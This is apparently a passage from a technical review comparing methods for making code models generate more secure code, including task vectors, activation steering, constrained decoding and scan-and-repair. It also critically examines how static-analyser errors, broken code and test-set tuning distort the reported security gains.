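SafeCoder's results vary a lot between research teams. Hasan and colleagues found that it barely helped on SecurityEval and made three of the four models less secure on another benchmark. Wendlinger and colleagues found that it broke about half of Code Llama's working programs, but it improved all six models in the tests described next. A method could lose to SafeCoder in one study and beat it in another, so beating it is not reliable evidence that the method is strong.

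### Adding and subtracting weight changes

SecVecCoder, from *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*, applies the idea of a steering vector to a model's weights. It trains two copies of the model, one to prefer secure code and one to prefer insecure code, and takes a task vector from each, called τ_sec and τ_insec here. The researchers compared three ways of combining them with the original weights W:

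```
negation:         W − θ τ_insec
contrast:         W + θ (τ_sec − τ_insec)
secure-anchored:  W + τ_sec − θ τ_insec
```

Subtracting the insecure vector is risky if it contains more than insecurity. Suppose the first coordinate of each vector represents security and the second skill at the training tasks. Ordinary fine-tuning might give τ_sec = (1, 2) and τ_insec = (−1, 2), because both copies learn the tasks. Subtracting τ_insec with θ = 1 changes the weights by (1, −2), which makes the model more secure but worse at the tasks.

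LPO reduces this problem because it trains mainly on the tokens that differ. It might give the vectors (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5), so negating the second changes the weights by (1, −0.5). Real models behave roughly this way. The cosine between the two vectors was between 0.33 and 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning, meaning they pointed in fairly similar directions, and between −0.73 and 0.03 with LPO.

SecVecCoder uses LPO and the secure-anchored formula with θ = 1.5. The table gives secure-pass rates, in percent, on 17 tasks from CodeGuard+.

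| Model | Unchanged | SVEN | SafeCoder | SCoDE | Secure vector only | SecVecCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 66.5 | 75.8 | 77.9 | 76.5 | 70.1 | 90.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 60.0 | 64.0 | 75.3 | 70.1 | 80.2 | 96.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B | 57.6 | 49.4 | 69.4 | 64.2 | 63.1 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 66.1 | 75.5 | 79.3 | 61.9 | 64.0 | 68.2 |
| StarCoder2 3B | 61.2 | 69.4 | 64.5 | 59.8 | 65.2 | 74.8 |
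| StarCoder2 7B | 58.2 | 62.4 | 68.0 | 57.2 | 64.2 | 70.6 |

SecVecCoder improved all six models, by 2.1 to 36.0 points, and was the best method on five. On DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, SafeCoder beat it by 11 points. Training towards secure code alone raised the rate by only 6 points, so about two-thirds of the average gain came from subtracting the insecure vector. The 6-point gain is a weak result for LPO, but here LPO was trained on only SVEN's 803 pairs.

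SecVecCoder raised the secure-pass rate by 2.0 to 39.1 points on 12 more tasks, which involved four flaws absent from its training data. SafeCoder did better on three of the models, but its training data included examples of three of those flaws.

The benchmark has only 17 tasks, so each is worth about 6 points. The models wrote their 100 programs per task with very little randomness, so a whole task could easily go from failing to passing. The researchers also picked θ = 1.5 by its average result on the same 17 tasks, though using one value for all six models limits how much this could have helped.

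No published test seems to compare SCS-Code, DuoSteer or CrypSteer with ProSec, LPO or SecVecCoder on the same tasks. The method in the table most similar to steering is SCoDE, which trains a "steering matrix" for the model's output layer and applies it during generation. SecVecCoder beat SCoDE on all six models, and on three of them SCoDE did worse than the unmodified model.

SCS-Code and SecVecCoder both used StarCoder2 7B and programs from CodeGuard+. SCS-Code, which adds one fixed vector, raised the secure-pass rate by 0.9 points, while SecVecCoder, which trains on pairs, raised it by 12.4. The tests were clearly different, since the unchanged model scored 45.5% in one study and 58.2% in the other, but the difference in gains is large enough that training on pairs can probably do more than adding one fixed vector.

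### Constraining the output or checking it afterwards

Constrained decoding, which beat SCS-Code on CodeGuard+ but not on CWEval, needs hand-written rules for each task and extra work during generation. CoSec replaces the rules with a small second model, trained on security, that adjusts the probability of each token. It roughly doubled generation time in the tests of *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors*. Another option is to let the model write freely, scan the result and ask for a repair. Xu and colleagues tried this with Phi-3 Mini, whose vulnerability rate without repairs was 40.8%. Allowing up to three repairs lowered the rate to 31.4%, five to 26.3% and ten to 19.4%, compared with 25.0% for ProSec without any repairs. This method can only repair flaws that the scanner finds, but the model can also review the code itself. When Blain and Noiseux asked models to review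 their own vulnerable code for security, the models identified 70 of 89 flaws. They didn't test how often the models raised false alarms on secure code.

### Costs and gains side by side

The choice of method depends partly on access to the model. People who use a closed model through an API usually can't reach its activations, so only its developer could steer it, but anyone can use prompting and scanning. For someone who has the weights, SCS-Code needs the least setup, and a developer can switch steering off for tasks where it does harm. Training takes more work at the start, but ProSec and SecVecCoder add no computation to each answer.

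The figures below come from different models and benchmarks, so they show the rough size of each effect but can't be used to rank the methods. "Flagged" means the share of programs that the evaluator found vulnerable.

| Method | Access needed | Data | Training cost | Cost at run time | Effect on security | Effect on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General security reminder (Blain and Noiseux) | Prompt | None | None | A few more tokens | Flagged: 65% → 61% | Not measured |
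| Hints (Yan and Yao) | Prompt | List of mistakes for each flaw | None | Longer prompt | Flagged: 42% → 17% | Correct: 58% → 40% |
| Self-critique, GPT-4 (Tony and colleagues) | Prompt | None | None | A review and a rewrite | Flaws per program: 0.76 → 0.27 | No tests run |
| SCS-Code | Activations | About 50 pairs | None beyond running the model on the pairs | One vector addition per token | Secure among working: up 0.4 to 5.4 points | Working: down 2.4 to up 4.1 points |
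| DuoSteer on Llama | Activations | About 9,300 pairs, plus about 400 per flaw for correctness | No weight training, but tests on 256 heads per flaw | Small additions at dozens of heads | Flagged: 42% → 16% | Correct: 58% → 65% |
| ProSec | Weights | Generated tasks, about $5 per flaw | One round of preference training | None | Flagged: 51% → 33% and 52% → 26% | Slightly up on separate tests |
| LPO | Weights | About 10,000 generated pairs | About 48 hours on four GPUs, apparently including evaluation | A written explanation before the code | Flagged: about 55% → 11 to 21% | Up 1 to 7 points on HumanEval |
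| SecVecCoder | Weights | 803 pairs | 0.7 to 1.8 GPU-hours | None | Secure among working: up 6 to 25 points | Working: down 4 to up 16 points |
| Constrained decoding | Token probabilities | Rules for each task | None | Extra work on each token | Secure-pass rate: up 2 to 10 points | Counted in the secure-pass rate |
| Scanning and up to five repairs | Prompt and an analyser | None | None | A scan and up to five rewrites | Flagged: 41% → 26% | Not measured |

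## How far can the reported gains be trusted?

The largest gains from steering are probably real, at least for the small models and short tasks researchers tested. Many of the smaller gains could come from chance, from tuning settings on the test questions, or from a change in which flaws the static analyser detects. Static analysers also miss a large share of flaws, but that alone doesn't make steering look better than it is.

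### What static analysers get wrong

Checking an analyser on generated code requires establishing independently which programs are vulnerable. In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had reviewers label 1,080 Python programs written by GPT-4o. The reviewers judged each program only on the flaw its task was meant to test.

| | Programs called secure | Vulnerable programs caught | Alarms that were correct |
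|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 61% | | |
| CodeQL | 80% | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 60% | 54% | 52% |

Semgrep's overall figure is almost the same as the reviewers', but only because its errors cancel out. It missed about 200 vulnerable programs and flagged about 200 secure ones.

These programs may have been harder than usual for analysers because GPT-4o had already criticised and rewritten its own code, probably removing the obvious flaws. For example, neither analyser flagged a program that checks that a redirect goes to `example.com` but may accept an address such as `example.com@evil.com`. A browser treats the part before the @ as a user name and goes to `evil.com`.

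Other estimates of CodeQL's accuracy vary. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) found that CodeQL caught 28% of flaws and that 62.5% of its alarms were correct. *Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (2026) found that 82% of alarms were correct in a manual audit of generated projects, but the audit covered only alarms, so it couldn't find missed flaws. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analysers, found that nearly all of their developers had evaluated them on custom benchmarks.

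*Broken by Default*, by Blain and Noiseux, reports the most extreme result, using formal verification. They wrote the condition for a flaw as a formula and gave it to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. For `malloc(n * sizeof(int))`, Z3 looks for an n that makes the product wrap round to a smaller number. If it finds one, the overflow is possible.

Z3 proved a flaw in 90 of 250 programs. CodeQL found none of the 90, and six analysers together found two. Those two detections were partly luck, because Semgrep was warning about `strcat`, a risky C function that happened to be in the same code.

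This is closer to a worst case than to a typical error rate. Most of the 90 programs are in C, and the flaws the analysers missed were mainly in memory-allocation arithmetic. Steering studies mostly test for flaws such as injection, which analysers routinely check for. The formula also assumes 32-bit arithmetic. On a 64-bit machine, `sizeof` returns a 64-bit number, so the same multiplication wouldn't wrap for the same n.

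### How these errors affect a measured gain

The share of programs that an analyser flags depends on two error rates:

```
flagged = (share of vulnerable programs caught) × vulnerable
        + (share of secure programs flagged)    × secure
```

In the test by Firouzi and Ghafari, CodeQL caught 34% of vulnerable programs and flagged about 11% of secure ones. Suppose steering halves the true vulnerability rate, from 40% to 20%, and CodeQL's error rates stay the same:

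```
before:  0.34 × 40% + 0.11 × 60% = 20.2%
after:   0.34 × 20% + 0.11 × 80% = 15.6%
```

Constant errors make steering look less effective than it is. A real gain of 20 points would appear as a gain of less than 5.

Steering could distort the results by changing CodeQL's error rates. Suppose 40% of the programs are still vulnerable after steering, but their flaws take forms that CodeQL catches only 10% of the time. The flagged share would drop to 10.6%, about half of what it was, even though no program had become safer. An incomplete fix like the redirect check could have this effect.

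DuoSteer is particularly open to this problem. In *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, Yan and Yao used CodeQL both to sort the programs from which they built the security vectors and to score the results. The vectors may therefore partly point away from whatever CodeQL detects. Yan and Yao acknowledge that their vulnerability rate is best read as the rate of detectable vulnerabilities.

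Adding a second analyser helps somewhat. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes its own CodeQL score as a proxy and also uses a benchmark that combines CodeQL with SonarQube. But about 42% of the vulnerable programs in Firouzi and Ghafari's study went undetected by both CodeQL and Semgrep.

Running the code and attacking it, as CWEval does, is a better check than using analysers. In tests by Wendlinger and colleagues, SCS-Code raised Llama 3.1's secure-pass rate by 3.2 points on CWEval and by the same amount on CodeGuard+, which uses analysers to judge security. The gain is small, but it doesn't come only from avoiding patterns that analysers flag.

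### Code that is secure because it doesn't work

Tessa, Olatunji and colleagues (2026), in *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?*, re-tested SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec with stricter checks. PromSec repeatedly repairs the code and rewrites the prompt until an analyser finds nothing wrong. The benchmark, CodeSecEval, has unit tests that check whether a program works and whether it has the flaw being tested for. The percentages in the table are out of all the programs each method should have produced.

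| Method | Secure according to CodeQL | Secure according to Bandit | Working and secure in unit tests | Failed to run correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 66.3 | 61.2 | 5.8 | 46.0 |
| SafeCoder | 64.8 | 54.6 | 3.0 | 37.0 |
| PromSec | 98.5 | 80.7 | 13.3 | 60.0 |

Tessa and colleagues conclude that static analysers overestimate security by a factor of 7 to 21. That comparison is a little unfair to CodeQL, which doesn't try to check whether code works. The table also has no unmodified models, so it can't show whether the three methods did more good than harm, and the models behind them are old. (The team also reports a "consensus" score for programs that pass the unit tests and every analyser. It is higher than the score for the unit tests alone, which is impossible, so the table leaves it out.)

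The results show that a security score can be misleading by itself. PromSec had both the highest CodeQL score and the most broken programs. When the team reversed the security advice in the prompts, for example by changing "validate inputs" to "disable input validation", PromSec's CodeQL score rose to 99.4%, but only 3.1% of its programs were working and secure.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Secure Code Generation* (2025) examined cases where working programs became secure but broken under four existing methods. In most cases, the model had removed the code that contained the flaw or written something irrelevant.

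Some security scores leave out broken code. Wendlinger and colleagues point out that SafeCoder's developers remove programs that don't compile before calculating its scores. If 60 of 100 programs don't compile and 36 of the other 40 are secure, the security rate is 90%, even though at most 36 of the 100 are both secure and usable.

### Correct, safe, or both

DuoSteer's joint score, correctness × (1 − vulnerability rate), only estimates how many programs are both correct and safe. For unsafe deserialization (CWE-502) without steering, 30 of 51 programs were correct and 18 were safe, meaning that CodeQL didn't flag them. The joint score is 30/51 × 18/51, or 20.8%. The true share depends on how the two groups overlap:

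| Overlap | Correct and safe | Correct but flagged | Incorrect but safe | Incorrect and flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As large as possible | 18 | 12 | 0 | 21 |
| As if unrelated | 10.6 | 19.4 | 7.4 | 13.6 |
| As small as possible | 0 | 30 | 18 | 3 |

All three rows have 30 correct programs and 18 safe ones, but the share of programs that are both correct and safe ranges from 0% to 35.3%. The joint score is calculated as if the middle row were the true case.

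With DuoSteer, 48 programs were correct and CodeQL flagged none, so exactly 48, or 94.1%, were both. Even if the unsteered share was 35.3%, the gain is 58.8 points. The same calculation for all five flaws in Llama 3.1 shows which improvements don't depend on the overlap:

| Flaw | Correct and safe, no steering | Correct and safe, DuoSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 40.0–67.1% | 31.4–61.4% |
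| Cross-site scripting | 35.3–45.1% | 78.4–82.4% |
| Code injection | 0–25.5% | 0–27.5% |
| Certificate validation | 35.3–41.2% | 52.9–60.8% |
| Unsafe deserialization | 0–35.3% | 94.1% |

DuoSteer must have increased the share of programs that are both correct and safe for cross-site scripting, certificate validation and unsafe deserialization. For the other two flaws, that share could have risen or fallen. Yan and Yao have correctness and safety labels for every program, so they could find out by counting the programs that are both.

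The correctness labels aren't exact either. A human agreed with GPT-4.1's labels on 467 of 500 programs, which is good, but GPT-4.1 had instructions to count even an unhandled edge case as an error. It judged 25.5% of the unsteered code injection programs correct, while 43.1% passed the benchmark's unit tests. Those tests cover only a few fixed cases per task.

### Small numbers of tasks

No flagged programs out of 51 doesn't mean a vulnerability rate of zero. The Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a range for a proportion, has a simple upper limit when the count is zero:

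```
upper limit = z² / (n + z²)
            = 3.84 / (51 + 3.84)
            = 7.0%
```

Here n is the number of programs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. If the true rate of flagged programs were 7%, a run of 51 would still contain none about 2.5% of the time. This limit covers only flaws that CodeQL detects, so the true rate of flawed programs could be higher.

The unsteered rate has an interval of about 51 to 76%, so chance can't explain the drop, though it could explain many of the smaller changes. Yan and Yao compared DuoSteer with the unsteered models by repeatedly resampling the test tasks. On Llama, the improvement in the joint score was clear for cross-site scripting and unsafe deserialization and borderline for certificate validation. On Qwen, it was clear only for cross-site scripting.

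The small differences are unstable. For path traversal on Llama, for example, DuoSteer lowered the joint score by 5.9 points when the model always took the most likely token, but raised it by 3.8 points with ordinary sampling. Neither change is statistically significant.

Generating more programs doesn't fully solve the problem if they come from the same few tasks. Wendlinger and colleagues report intervals of about one point either way for SCS-Code, but these come from ten runs on the same 91 tasks, so they show how much the score varies between runs, not how much it would change with new tasks. A gain of 3.2 points equals about three more tasks out of 91. Lu and colleagues resampled their prompts for CrypSteer's overall results, but the score for each type of misuse is based on only 20 prompts.

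### Settings chosen on the test questions

DuoSteer's reported results use the settings that did best on the test tasks, and choosing settings this way favours lucky ones. Suppose 25 settings all have a true success rate of 50%. With 51 tasks, each measured rate would typically be off by about 7 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 25 would score about 64% on average, despite being no better than the rest. The effect is smaller in practice because the settings are tested on the same tasks, so their errors are related.

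In an appendix, Yan and Yao chose the settings on 100 separate pairs of programs per flaw and then ran the test once more. These are the joint scores for Llama:

| Flaw | No steering | Settings chosen on test tasks | Settings chosen on separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path traversal | 48.9 | 43.0 | 42.0 |
| Cross-site scripting | 40.7 | 79.1 | 75.9 |
| Code injection | 12.5 | 17.2 | 13.4 |
| Certificate validation | 38.8 | 56.0 | 49.8 |
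| Unsafe deserialization | 20.8 | 94.1 | 94.1 |

The average gain fell only from 25.5 to 22.7 points. The two largest gains hardly changed, but certificate validation lost over a third of its gain and code injection lost most of it. The scores in the last column better indicate what a developer could expect on similar tasks.

SCS-Code has less of this problem. Wendlinger and colleagues used two-choice questions instead of the benchmark to choose the layer, and did little tuning. This may be one reason its gains look modest next to DuoSteer's.

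### Structural validity and working code

Lu and colleagues checked the structure of CrypSteer's programs instead of running them. A valid program has to parse or compile and make the required calls. It also has to import libraries that exist, use supported cryptographic functions, pass suitable arguments and connect the steps into a complete operation.

The researchers did not run the code because the programs had no common way of taking input or returning output. In an AI-assisted review of 500 programs, only 76 seemed suitable for reusable functional tests. The automatic checks seem accurate. One author reviewed 600 programs without knowing their automatic labels and disagreed with 9 of the labels for structure and 16 of those for security.

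But a program can pass every check and still be wrong:

```python
def check_password(password, salt, stored):
    key = hashlib.pbkdf2_hmac("sha256", password.encode(), salt, 1000)
    return key != stored
```

This function turns a password into a key with real calls and sensible arguments, but it compares with `!=` instead of `==`, so it rejects the right password and accepts any other. It would probably still count as structurally valid because the cryptographic operation is complete.

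It would also pass the evaluator's check for too few rounds, which accepts 1,000 even though the secure examples behind the steering vector use 100,000. CrypSteer's results therefore show that steering changes which cryptographic options a model chooses, but they are weaker evidence that developers would get more usable code.

### Larger tasks

The benchmarks for DuoSteer, SCS-Code and CrypSteer consist of short, self-contained tasks. A coding agent reads and edits files in an existing project, runs commands and responds to the results. The *Last Secure Code Benchmark* results in the first section suggest that this is much harder to do securely, even for the best models.

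A security vector may help less when an agent works in a large project. In a short function, opening a file whose name comes from a user is a flaw unless the function checks the name. In a large project, the check may be in another file, so the model has to find out whether it exists. Pushing the model towards secure-looking code can't supply that information. A vector added at every token would also affect the agent's plans and commands, and tests on single functions can't measure those effects.

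Scoring is harder too, because analysers can produce many false alarms on whole projects. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) reports that CodeQL gave 6,345 warnings of one type, possible use of a null pointer, on the multimedia project gpac. An estimated 76% were false, based on a sample that OpenAI's Codex judged.

### Larger and reasoning models

Mixture of Corrections, SCS-Code, DuoSteer and CrypSteer used models with 3 to 16 billion parameters. Wendlinger and colleagues expect their results to carry over to larger models because other researchers have found similar concepts in models of different sizes, but they didn't test this. Yan and Yao call it an open question whether models with 70 or 405 billion parameters have similar security heads.

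The available results don't settle how far the reported gains can be trusted. Mixture of Corrections helped the 7B version of Qwen2.5-Coder much more than the 14B version, so the benefit doesn't simply grow with model size. Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI steered GPT-4o, but neither reported testing whether steering made the model's code more secure.

On CWEval, current flagship models do far better without steering than Llama 3.1 8B does with it. Flagship models probably no longer make some of Llama's mistakes, so fixing those mistakes reveals little about the flaws that remain in flagship models.

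Reasoning models write out their thoughts before the code, so a vector added at every token would change those thoughts as well. This could help by making the model consider security earlier, or do harm by disrupting its reasoning. A reasoning model may also need steering less, since it can identify a risk in its reasoning and then avoid it. A fair test would compare steering with a simple security reminder on the same reasoning model and count the programs that both work and withstand an attack.
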